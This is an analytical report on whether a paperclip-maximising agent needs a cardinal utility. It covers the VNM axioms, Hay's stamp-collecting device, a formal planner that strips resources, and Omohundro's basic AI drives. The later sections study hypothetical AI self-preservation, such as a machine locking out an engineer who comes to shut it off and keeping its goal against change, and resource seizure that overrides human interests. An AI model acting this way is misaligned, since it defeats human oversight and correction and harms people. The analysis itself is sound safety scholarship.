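# Expected-Paperclip Maximisers and Expected-Utility Maximisers: Does an Agent Need a Cardinal Utility?

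## What the two kinds of agent are, and what the utility theorem says

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. In this theory, an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result of its options and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Economists use the theory to model people and firms, philosophers use it as a standard of rational choice, and writers on AI safety use it to reason about how a capable machine with a fixed goal would behave. Their best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only goal is to create paperclips.

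An *expected-paperclip maximiser* is a machine designed to output the action with the highest predicted average number of paperclips. An *expected-utility maximiser* is any agent whose choices rank options by the probability-weighted average of some utility function, whatever that function measures and whatever goes on inside the agent. An expected-paperclip maximiser is therefore also an expected-utility maximiser, at least when the averages are finite, but many expected-utility maximisers have utility functions that don't depend on paperclips. An agent that always prefers more paperclips to fewer may fit neither description, in which case it is an open question whether it needs a cardinal utility or only a ranking of outcomes.

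### The paperclip design

In *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky defines the machine as one that takes "the action it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips". He adds that its utility function is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. This means that the ten-thousandth paperclip adds as much utility as the first if it lasts as long.

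Those two sentences were written at different times. The revision history of *Paperclip maximizer* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) shows that the first version, from July 2015, starts from the linear utility function and has no sentence about outputting an action. That sentence was added later and placed first, probably in an edit of 19 December 2015, judging by the number of characters that changed. It is easier to read but less precise. If an agent is unsure what its actions will do, "the action it believes will lead to the greatest number" could mean the action with the highest average number of paperclips, or the one whose most likely outcome has the most paperclips. The linear utility function makes clear that the average is meant.

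Written as a formula, and counting paperclips instead of paperclip-seconds for simplicity, the design is:

choose the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | *a*) × N(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and N(*o*) is the number of paperclips in it. Decision theorists disagree about what "given the action" should mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes an evidential reading, on which P(*o* | *a*) is an ordinary conditional probability, from a causal one. Under either reading, the machine weighs a small sure batch of paperclips against a large unlikely one in the same way.

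Yudkowsky allows for a bounded maximiser, which need not find the best of all possible actions. It only has to prefer, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. A comment under a copy of the *Paperclip maximizer* entry from Arbital, an online encyclopedia project, explains that the phrase often refers more loosely to any AI whose goal misses human preferences and leaves a world just as worthless by human standards. This report uses the narrow sense because it has a formula.

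Suppose the machine has three actions open to it:

- A yields 40 paperclips for certain.
- B yields 100 paperclips with probability 0.6, and otherwise none.
- C yields 10,000 paperclips with probability 0.01, and otherwise none.

The averages are 40, 60 and 100. The machine takes C, although C produces nothing at all ninety-nine times in a hundred.

### Rankings and scales

An *ordinal* utility function gives better outcomes higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any change that keeps the order gives an equally good ordinal utility function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent has such a function over a finite set of options exactly when it can compare every pair and its comparisons are consistent from pair to pair.

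This freedom matters only when someone takes an average, because the option with the highest average can depend on which numbers they chose. The outcomes in the example are 0, 40, 100 and 10,000 paperclips. Ordinal utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 record their order correctly, and so do 0, 3, 4 and 5. With 0, 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 1 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.03 for C, so B ranks first. With 0, 3, 4 and 5, they are 3, 2.4 and 0.05, so A ranks first. The raw paperclip counts also record the order correctly, and with them C ranks first.

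A *cardinal* utility function carries more information than an ordinal one because the relative sizes of the differences between its numbers have meaning. Only its zero and unit are conventional, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to call one twice as hot as the other, but whether the temperature rose more in the morning than it fell in the evening doesn't depend on the scale. Changing a utility function's zero and unit shifts and stretches every option's average utility in the same way, so the same option still has the highest average.

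A count of paperclips is measured on an even stronger scale, because its zero is not a convention. But the scale of the count does not determine how the agent's preferences depend on the number of paperclips. A machine can count perfectly well while each additional paperclip matters less to its choices than the one before.

For a while many economists thought cardinal utility was a mistake. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, recounts the challenge from Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" in the early twentieth century. Someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk reveals an order. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, but so do 100, 0 and −8, and the ordinalists asked what could make one set of numbers right. The philosopher Frank Ramsey found an answer in 1926 by looking at choices between gambles, and the mathematician John von Neumann and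 the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

To apply the method to paperclips, we assign a utility of 0 to the worst outcome, no paperclips, and 1 to the best, 10,000 paperclips. The utility of 100 paperclips is then the chance of getting 10,000 (and otherwise nothing) that the agent treats as exactly as good as 100 for sure. For the expected-paperclip maximiser it is 0.01, since a one per cent chance of 10,000 averages out at 100. For a machine that maximises the average of ln(1+N), where N is the number of paperclips, it is about 0.50, because the natural logarithm climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The two machines therefore choose differently between some gambles, even though they rank the outcomes identically.

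### The four axioms

The method assumes that the agent's choices between gambles are coherent. Suppose an agent ranks 100 paperclips between none and 10,000, yet prefers the 100 to every gamble between those two outcomes. No chance of getting the 10,000 then makes the gamble exactly as good as the 100, so the method assigns the 100 no utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms are the conditions that rule out such failures.

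They apply to preferences between lotteries. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) defines a *lottery*, for the proof-checking program Lean 4, as an assignment of probabilities to finitely many outcomes, where no probability is negative and they add up to one. A, B and C are all lotteries, though A has a single certain outcome. Mixing two lotteries gives another lottery. If a fair coin decides between A and B, the result is a 0.5 chance of 40 paperclips, a 0.3 chance of 100 and a 0.2 chance of none.

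*Completeness* requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent that finds two lotteries incomparable violates the axiom. How much this demands depends on what preference is. If preferring an option just means picking it, an agent that must pick satisfies completeness automatically. If preference is a judgement about which option is better, as most philosophers think, it is much less clear that rationality requires a judgement about every pair, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many hold it does not.

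*Transitivity* requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual argument for it is the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It has some paperclips and holds C. It gives up one paperclip to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. It then holds C again and has three fewer paperclips.

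Schwarz points out that a machine that knows which offers are coming can escape the money pump by working backwards from the last offer and stopping after the first swap. But he also gives a rearranged series of offers in which an agent with the same circular preferences and full foresight still accepts an avoidable loss. The general claim behind a *coherence argument* is that an agent that violates the axioms will follow a strategy that is certain to do worse than some other strategy. Schwarz thinks such arguments work against almost all violations of the axioms. The money pump above shows this only for circular preferences, and an agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked needs separate treatment.

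*Continuity* requires that, for any three lotteries in strict order of preference, the agent prefers some mixture of the best and the worst to the middle one, and prefers the middle one to some other mixture of them. If the three outcomes are 10,000, 100 and 0 paperclips, the expected-paperclip maximiser prefers a 0.02 chance of 10,000 to a sure 100, and prefers a sure 100 to a 0.005 chance of 10,000. A machine that refuses any risk of ending with nothing violates the axiom, because it prefers a sure 100 even to a 0.999999 chance of 10,000. Some people find continuity unreasonable for a similar reason: they say that no chance of winning ten dollars, however high, would justify a gamble that might kill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street, at some risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

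*Independence* is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes the agent's preference between them. Suppose the machine prefers B to A, and then learns that a coin toss will decide whether the factory runs at all. If the coin lands tails, there will be no paperclips whichever option the machine chose, so Independence requires it to still prefer B.

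People violate independence, plausible as it sounds, in a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. This version uses the encyclopedia's numbers, with paperclips in place of dollars and a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between 2,400 paperclips for sure and a gamble that gives 2,500 on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one. The second choice is between 2,400 on 34 tickets and 2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing otherwise. Replacing the 2,400 that both options give on the same 66 tickets with nothing turns the first choice into the second, so independence requires the same answer both times. With dollars at stake, many people take the sure thing in the first choice and the chance of 2,500 in the second, and no assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both choices maximise expected utility. The expected-paperclip maximiser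 takes the chance of 2,500 both times, by the same margin of nine expected paperclips: 2,409 against 2,400, then 825 against 816.

### The theorem

The VNM theorem, for finitely many outcomes, has two parts. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, from outcomes to real numbers, such that the agent ranks every pair of lotteries by the average

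Σ *p*(*x*) × *u*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability the lottery gives to outcome *x*. The other part is the uniqueness clause. Any function *v* that represents the same preferences in this way has the form *v* = *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero. For the paperclip design *u* = N works, and so does 4N + 1, but N² and ln(1+N) do not, although each of them puts the outcomes in the same order. The theorem takes for granted that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Schwarz lists this as a fifth axiom.

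Li reports machine-checked proofs of existence and uniqueness, but they provide less support than they seem to, because the printed continuity axiom is misstated. It applies even when the middle lottery ties with the best one. A paperclip maximiser would then have to prefer a mixture of 10,000 paperclips and none to 10,000 for sure, which independence forbids. Only an agent that is indifferent between everything can satisfy all the printed axioms. The misstatement doesn't threaten the theorem itself, and Schwarz's version avoids the problem by requiring strict preference at both steps.

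One direction of the theorem is easy to check for the paperclip machine. Write E(*p*) for the average number of paperclips in lottery *p*. Averages are linear in the probabilities, so a mixture that gives *p* with probability α and *r* otherwise has the average

α × E(*p*) + (1 − α) × E(*r*)

The machine ranks lotteries by E, and the rest is arithmetic.

- Completeness and transitivity hold because E(*p*) is an ordinary number, and of two numbers one is larger or they are equal, with no circles.
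- For independence, mix *p* and *q* each with the same *r*. The two averages then differ by α × (E(*p*) − E(*q*)), which has the same sign as the original difference whenever α is above zero.
- For continuity, let α run from 0 to 1 in a mixture of the best lottery and the worst. The average moves in a straight line from the worst value to the best, so it crosses the middle value exactly once, with losing mixtures on one side and winning mixtures on the other.

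The argument requires every average to be finite. This is always true with finitely many outcomes, but it can fail for a machine with no limit on its paperclip count. The argument still works if we replace N with ln(1+N) or any other real-valued function of the outcome, so the axioms give a designer no reason to value paperclips linearly rather than along a curve.

### From a quantity to preferences, and back

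The engineer who builds an expected-paperclip maximiser starts with the number of paperclips and derives the machine's preferences between lotteries by calculating expected values. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with an agent's preferences and derive a utility function from them, a method Schwarz describes as applying the rule of maximising expected utility "backwards". The engineer can therefore say what the machine is for before it makes any choices. Someone who knows only that an agent satisfies the axioms cannot, because the agent's utility function might track paperclips, human happiness, or a mixture of things that has no name.

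The theorem also does not imply that the agent contains the function, and the more careful summaries are worded to reflect this. In abramdemski's *VNM Theorem*, another LessWrong entry, a preference relation that meets the axioms "must be representable by" the maximising of an expectation. Yudkowsky and alexei, in *Expected utility agent*, write of agents that can or cannot "be viewed as" maximising expected utility. Two machines could behave identically even if one multiplies probabilities by paperclip counts and adds up the results, while the other uses a very long table, compiled by somebody else, that lists the choice to make between any two options it will ever meet. The same utility function represents both machines, but only the first computes expected utility. The difference could matter to anyone who wants to change the goal, because the first machine's program contains a quantity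 they could edit, whereas the second has only table entries.

Philosophers who use the theorem to argue that rational agents maximise expected utility also need the premise that the function the theorem gives is the agent's true utility function. Schwarz lists this premise separately, and one could accept every axiom and still doubt it.

A limited record of choices settles even less. The uniqueness clause depends on preferences over all the lotteries that one can form by mixing, which is an infinite set. Suppose an observer has seen the machine rank only C over B over A. A utility function equal to the paperclip count would explain this. So would one that agrees with the count up to 100 but values 10,000 paperclips at 7,000, since C then averages 70, still ahead of 60 and 40. The observer needs further gambles to tell the two apart. (Whether a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour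 whatever is a separate problem, which a robot that only twitches brings out better.)

### What "maximise paperclips" leaves open

Three machines might choose between A, B and C by different rules. The first ranks them by the mean number of paperclips. The second ranks them by the median, which is the middle result when all the possible results are ordered by size and weighted by probability. The third ranks them by the mean of ln(1+N).

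| Option | Mean of N | Median of N | Mean of ln(1+N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 40 for sure | 40 | 40 | **3.71** |
| B: 100 with probability 0.6 | 60 | **100** | 2.77 |
| C: 10,000 with probability 0.01 | **100** | 0 | 0.09 |

Each machine makes a different choice, but all three agree whenever the outcomes are certain. The mean and median of a certain 40 are both 40, and ln(1+N) always rises with N, so all three machines choose 41 paperclips over 40 and 10,000 over 100. Each could fairly be called a "paperclip maximiser" in the ordinary sense.

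The machine that averages ln(1+N) satisfies all four axioms, so it is an expected-utility maximiser, but it is not an expected-paperclip maximiser. The median machine, by contrast, does not average anything. It chooses between these options using only the probabilities and the order of the outcomes by size, so it would choose the same way if someone relabelled the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and 3.

So an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible determines what a machine should do when it can foresee the results, but not which of A, B and C it should choose. In Yudkowsky's entry, the choice of C follows from the sentence about a linear utility function.

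## A machine that counts: the stamp-collecting device and a formal planner

A paperclip maximiser that knows exactly what each of its actions will produce seems to need only to tell which of two numbers is larger. Two accounts of a counting machine come close to this case. One is a short story about a device that collects stamps, and the other is a mathematical model of a planner that gathers resources from every part of its universe. The planner faces no uncertainty, but it still needs more than a ranking because it adds up scores from different places.

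### The stamp-collecting device

Nick Hay, a computer scientist, imagined a stamp collector who builds a machine to enlarge the collection. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S.*, an undated profile, includes an abridged version of the design, which has four steps:

1. The device runs for one year, with an internet connection through which it sends and receives packets of data.
2. It has a model of the universe. The model captures how likely each state of the world is, predicts the packets that will arrive and simulates the effects of the packets the device sends.
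3. For every possible sequence of packets, the model works out the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected.
4. The device sends the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

Most sequences of packets do nothing useful, but some are bids in online auctions, persuasive emails to other collectors, or programs that take over other people's computers. The device scores all of them, and it infects the internet if its model predicts that doing so yields the most stamps.

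Hay expects readers to object that the device would surely notice that the collector wanted something else, or that 170,000 stamps would be enough. He replies that the complete design contains no step that checks the collector's intentions or stops when there are enough stamps. In the story, the collector switches the device on and the world ends up filled with stamps.

No real computer could carry out step three. A single packet of 1,500 bytes, a common maximum size, can take about 10^3612 different forms. A real device could search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so whether it found the sequence that takes over the internet would depend on how it searched.

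The design is also less complete than Hay suggests. Step two includes how likely each state of the world is, but step three counts the stamps in "the final state", as if each sequence had only one. Suppose one sequence yields 150,000 stamps for certain, and another yields 200,000 with probability 0.55 and otherwise none. Hay's four steps fit both a device that counts the stamps in the most likely final state, which would choose the gamble, and a device that averages over all the final states, which would choose the certain 150,000 because the gamble averages only 110,000.

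Going by the most likely state also, oddly, makes the answer depend on how finely the model divides up the possibilities. Suppose a sequence fails in exactly one way, with probability 0.1, and succeeds in a hundred slightly different ways, each with probability 0.009. Its most likely final state is the failure, although it succeeds nine times in ten.

If the device is uncertain how sellers will reply, it might collect more stamps by waiting for a seller's answer before deciding what to send next. If its model predicts every reply correctly, fixing the whole year's packets at the start can work as well as any other plan.

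If the model gives each sequence one certain final state, these questions disappear. The device then only has to compare counts, so squaring every count, or changing the counts in any other way that keeps their order, would not change its output.

### What "leads to" leaves open

There is a separate problem with the words "leads to" in step four. Suppose a stamp dealer has a program that predicts the device's choices correctly 99 per cent of the time. Yesterday the dealer used it to predict whether the device would accept a gift of 1,000 stamps today. If the program predicted that the device would decline, the dealer posted a million stamps to the collector. Otherwise the dealer posted nothing. Today the device receives the offer of 1,000 stamps. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory.

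On the evidential reading, the device calculates the expected number of stamps given each choice. Declining is strong evidence that the million are in the post, so the expected number is 990,000. Accepting gives an expected 11,000, from a one per cent chance of the million plus the 1,000, so the device declines. On the causal reading, it calculates what difference its choice makes. Accepting adds 1,000 stamps whether or not the million are already in the post, so the device accepts.

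The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow both answers. They constrain preferences between lotteries, and both devices rank lotteries by the average number of stamps. The devices disagree about which lottery goes with which action. A better scale for measuring stamps wouldn't settle the disagreement either. If the dealer's program never made mistakes, the evidential device would compare a million stamps with 1,000, the causal device would still reason that accepting adds stamps whatever is in the post, and both arguments would depend only on which outcome has more stamps.

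*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) leaves the question open and adds a third candidate, functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. According to the paper, the choice between the three theories rarely affects practical decisions today but may be crucial for understanding how a superintelligent machine would reason.

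### A planner with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe a counting machine far more precisely. Their subject is *convergent instrumental goals*, aims such as survival and acquiring resources that serve most final goals. Other writers had argued informally that a capable machine would pursue such aims whatever its final goal, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to support that argument with mathematics.

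The universe in their model consists of separate regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every time step the planner takes one action in each region. The action and the region's current state together determine the region's next state.

The planner also holds a set of resources, which it divides between the regions. What it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there, and those actions may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. It keeps whatever it doesn't allocate, and it can always halt without using any resources. Besides matter and energy, resources include any technology that makes new actions possible and whatever the planner needs to reach a distant region.

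A strategy is a full list of actions and allocations from start to finish, and it is feasible if the planner has the resources for every action when the time comes. Each region *i* has its own utility function, *Uᵢ*, which gives a number to each state *sᵢ* of that region. The planner adds up the numbers for the final states:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *Uₙ*(*sₙ*)

It then carries out a feasible strategy with the highest total. If several strategies tie, the model does not specify which one it picks.

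The assumptions are strong. All the sets are finite, so there are finitely many possible totals and one of them must be the highest. Every strategy has exactly one result, and the planner knows what it is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the planner more or less omniscient. They describe it as maximising expected utility, but their definitions contain no probabilities, so the expected utility of a strategy is just its utility. Regions affect one another only through the planner's resources, so smoke from one region, for example, never drifts into another.

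Two further features make gathering resources look easier than it might be in practice. The planner acts in every region at once, so work in one place takes no attention away from another. Only the final state matters and a strategy can be any length, so delay has no penalty. But a machine like Hay's, which has a year to collect its stamps, would sometimes leave resources alone because fetching them would take too long.

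### Cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the planner *indifferent* to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. Their theorems give conditions under which the planner will not ignore a region to which it is indifferent.

They call an action *null* if it produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every action preserves the resources it uses and at least one action produces something new. A cheap lunch that needs no initial resources is a *free lunch*. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy has not allocated to other regions. Their example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and recovers it later. The panels fit the definition only if they recover that energy within a single time step, because each action must preserve what it uses.

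The first result is a lemma about a strategy with only null actions in some region. If the planner replaces those actions with a compatible cheap lunch, it never has fewer resources than under the original strategy, so it can carry out the rest of the strategy unchanged. Every other region then ends in the same state. If the planner is indifferent to the region where it took the cheap lunch, total utility is the same.

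So if the original strategy was optimal, the strategy with the cheap lunch is optimal too. This shows only that the planner *may* take resources from the region, since it has no reason to prefer either of two tied strategies. With a free lunch, the result holds whatever the planner values in the other regions.

A stronger theorem covers cases where the resources are useful. Suppose the universe contains a factory and a forest, and the planner is indifferent to the forest. It can make at most 50 paperclips without timber but 80 with timber for fuel, and felling trees is a cheap lunch, so every optimal strategy takes something from the forest. In general, if a cheap lunch in a region the planner is indifferent to lets it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal strategy takes something from that region.

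The last theorem allows the planner to place some value on the forest. If the forest's state can change the total by at most 20, the 30 extra paperclips outweigh any possible loss and the planner still takes something. If the forest's state can change the total by 40, the theorem doesn't apply. Leaving the forest in its best state then gives 50 + 40 = 90. Felling gives 80 plus whatever value the felled forest retains, so the planner fells the trees if that remaining value is more than 10.

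Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the planner will "strip" such regions of resources, but the theorems guarantee only that an optimal strategy includes at least one action that produces a new resource. Collecting a few fallen branches would be enough if they were all the fuel the factory could use, and buying timber from people who lived in the forest would also be enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the planner to trade, but only while trade brings in more than it could get by force or other means.

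### The Bit Universe

Their worked example at the end of the paper does show a planner stripping a region. Each region of the "Bit Universe" is a row of *m* cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step, the planner can burn one 0 or 1 in each region, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 or a 1. Its utility is the sum of the number of 1s in each region, weighted by region.

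Suppose the planner gives one region, *h*, a weight of zero and all the others a positive weight. If the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the cells in *h*, or all but one. The result assumes the planner starts with no stored energy, since a large enough store would let it change every 0 and leave *h* alone.

Suppose each region has three cells, *h* contains 1, 0, 1, and the only other region contains 0, 0, 0 and has a weight of one. If the planner leaves *h* alone, it can at best burn one zero in the other region and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a total of 1. If it burns all of *h*, it can turn all three zeros into 1s, for a total of 3.

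The general proof supposes that an optimal strategy leaves two cells of *h* unburned. If another region still contains a 0, the planner could burn one of the two cells and turn that 0 into a 1, which raises the total. If no such 0 remains, the planner must have burned at least one cell outside *h*, because the cells it burned in *h* were not enough to change all the zeros. It could have kept that outside cell and burned one of the two leftover cells instead, using the other leftover cell to make the outside cell a 1 if it wasn't one already. This also raises the total, so in either case the strategy was not optimal.

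If the planner gives *h* a positive weight, the cells it burns depend on their values and weights. Take three cells in three regions: a 1 with weight 1, a 0 with weight 2 and a 0 with weight 3. The planner burns the 0 with weight 2 and uses the energy to turn the 0 with weight 3 into a 1, for a total of 4. Burning the 1 instead would give at most 3. So the planner burns a cell in a region with a higher weight and keeps one in a region with a lower weight. For any positive weight on *h*, it leaves at most one 0 there, since it could burn one of two 0s to turn the other into a 1.

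Benson-Tilsen and Soares use *h* for the region where humans live, and conclude that the planner is unlikely to satisfy human preferences about it. This conclusion depends on the non-mathematical premise that human preferences are complicated and independent of the planner's. If people wanted rows of 1s, a large weight on *h* would suit them.

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even if resources are abundant elsewhere, Tipler would have to show that taking them from Earth would use up more than it yields. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the biomass on an average square metre stores roughly another hundred million. The reply is convincing for a planner that can work everywhere at once, but a machine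 with limited attention could gain from Earth's energy and still gain more by working elsewhere.

### Why adding up regions needs more than a ranking

The planner's choice depends only on the order of the totals. If someone squared every total, or took its logarithm when all the totals were positive, the same strategy would come out on top. But the totals are sums, and the order of the scores within each region does not determine the order of the sums. Suppose the planner must choose between two plans in a universe with two regions:

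| Plan | Region 1 | Region 2 | Total | Total squared | Sum of the squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | **4** | **16** | 8 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | **9** |

Plan X wins by 4 to 3, and squaring the totals leaves it ahead. If we square each region's score before adding, Y wins by 9 to 8. Squaring keeps the order of the scores within each region, since 3 is still better than 2 and 2 better than 0. So someone who knew only how the planner ranked the states of each region could not tell which plan it would choose.

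If the scores are numbers of paperclips, plan X makes four and plan Y makes three. A planner that squared each region's count before adding would pick Y, even though it would prefer more paperclips to fewer in any single region.

Some changes of scale don't affect how the plans rank. Adding 10 to every score in region 2 adds 10 to every plan's total, so each region can have its own zero. Multiplying all the scores in both regions by the same positive number also keeps the ranking the same. But if we divide only region 2's scores by four, X falls to 2.5 and Y wins with 3. The regions therefore need a common unit, which is one paperclip for a machine that counts paperclips.

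The planner needs a common unit even though it knows the result of every plan, so the need does not come from risk. We can also find the unit without using gambles. If the planner, starting from the same state of the universe, is indifferent between an improvement in region 1 and an improvement in region 2, the two are equally large on its scale. A rich enough set of such trade-offs fixes the relative sizes of the differences. The resulting scale may differ from the one the VNM theorem would give. For example, a planner could add up paperclips across regions but, when unsure of the results, rank plans by the expected logarithm of the total.

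Only some of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results need a common unit. When the planner is indifferent to the forest, it only has to compare 80 paperclips in the factory with 50, so a ranking is enough. When it places some value on the forest, the theorem relies on comparing a gain of 30 in the factory with a loss of up to 20 in the forest, which is meaningful only in a common unit. In the Bit Universe, a planner with no interest in *h* burns it even if it knows only that an extra 1 elsewhere is an improvement. It needs the weights to decide whether to give up a 1 in one region for a 1 in another.

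### Survival and goal preservation from the count

At the start of their paper, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a simpler argument that doesn't use regions or lunches. Suppose a machine always performs the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips, and an engineer is on her way to switch it off. It predicts 1,000 paperclips if it lets her in and 5,000 if it locks the door, so it locks the door. It doesn't need a fear of death or a rule about survival to do this. If it is certain of the results, the size of the difference doesn't matter, and it would also lock the door for 1,001 paperclips.

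The argument depends on what the machine predicts. If the engineer plans to install a faster machine that will make 8,000 paperclips, the old machine lets her in. It also lets her in if blocking the door would use up more steel than the machine would turn into paperclips by surviving. The machine also needs a model that connects the off switch to the number of paperclips. Responsible Intelligent Systems' blog post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) makes this objection about chess programs, whose goal has meaning only inside the space of moves they search. A program that represents only board positions cannot work out that unplugging it would make it lose games.

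Benson-Tilsen and Soares's planner has a similar limitation, because it is not part of the universe it acts on. Their model can represent the planner's death only crudely, for example with states after which its actions have no effect.

The machine protects its goal for the same reason that it protects itself. If someone suggested that it preserve ecosystems instead, it would compare how many paperclips would result from keeping the old goal and from adopting the new one, as *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* explains. It would usually keep its old goal, since a machine devoted to ecosystems would make few paperclips. But the same paper imagines a more powerful AI that captures the machine and orders it to change its goal. If obeying would leave a thousand paperclips in the universe and refusing would leave none, the machine would obey.

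This reasoning works only if the machine judges the future by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its changes and evaluates them with its current utility function. Suppose a machine could replace its goal of making paperclips with counting grains of sand. It would switch if it scored the future by whatever goal it would have then, because there is a great deal of sand. Scoring the future by paperclips gives it a reason to keep its goal, but even then it must foresee how the new goal would change its behaviour.

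*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the idea that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to take a means its goals require, because it no longer has the goal that the means would serve. This may be a good objection to a claim about what rational agents ought to do, but it hardly applies to the paperclip machine, which still ranks actions by predicted paperclips when it decides whether to change its goal.

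### Omohundro's argument from rationality

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro makes similar predictions in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) without assuming that anyone has built a count into the machine. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Omohundro explains the reasoning in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Everything a system does uses space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do work). Inconsistent preferences waste these resources, as circular preferences do in a money pump. He calls such a flaw a "vulnerability" and bases his argument on vulnerabilities instead of axioms. He thinks it is hard to show that a system with a complicated history must obey a list of axioms, but easier to show that it loses resources if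 it doesn't.

Evolution removes only the flaws that cause trouble in practice. As an example, Omohundro remembers a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would also look for flaws that might appear in situations it had never faced. A version of the expected-utility theorem implies that a system without vulnerabilities behaves like a rational economic agent, with a utility function and a set of probabilities. Omohundro then derives four drives: to use resources efficiently, to survive, to acquire more resources, and to find creative ways of increasing utility.

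To get from rationality to the drives, Omohundro adds the condition that having more resources helps the system achieve its goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Its preferences could satisfy every axiom without giving it any reason to acquire more. The paperclip machine meets the condition wherever resources can become paperclips, because its goal is a higher count. The count also makes the first half of Omohundro's argument unnecessary, because a machine that ranks actions by a number cannot have circular preferences.

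Omohundro's argument would cover many more machines if it worked, including some whose designers never wrote down a goal. But it assumes that a system can find its own inconsistencies and tends to remove them. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro grants that a system has an incentive to remove them only if the repair doesn't take too many resources. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) adds that a system might also stay irrational because others would treat it worse if they knew it was rational, or because being irrational is part of its final goal.

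Omohundro also overstates the drive to survive. In the 2007 talk he claims that, for most agents, dying has the lowest possible utility, so they will do almost anything to avoid it. That is false of a machine that counts paperclips. If someone destroys it after it has made 10,000 paperclips, those 10,000 still count, and a future in which it survives but somebody melts them down may be worse.

In his March 2008 talk, Omohundro gives three exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, so that the agent does best by changing what is stored. A utility function might also take up so much memory that it is worth deleting a part the system never expects to use. Or an agent might add a desire for costly revenge and show it to its rivals as a deterrent, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. He also warns against building a chess robot to maximise the number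 in an internal register of games won, because it could increase the number without playing. For the same reason, a paperclip machine needs to count paperclips in the predicted world.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives other versions of the captured paperclip machine's choice, in which a system changes its goals as part of a bargain. A very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

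*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a gap in the general argument that capable agents will resist being switched off. According to that argument, surviving would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so agents with those goals are likely to try to survive. But an agent can have several final goals, and survival may serve one of them without serving the whole set, as with a machine meant both to make paperclips and to obey requests to shut down. Because the pure paperclip machine has only one goal, the gap doesn't affect it, but it is also a poor guide to machines with more than one.

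The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument refers to an agent's "chances" of achieving its goal. This also fits a counting machine badly, because making as many paperclips as possible has no fixed endpoint. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. For a machine that knows the results of its actions, promoting the goal can mean making more paperclips. When the results are uncertain, it could mean raising the average number, or raising the chance of making at least some target number. If the target were 1,000, a machine that had already made 1,000 paperclips and was certain to keep them could not raise its chance of meeting the target by surviving.

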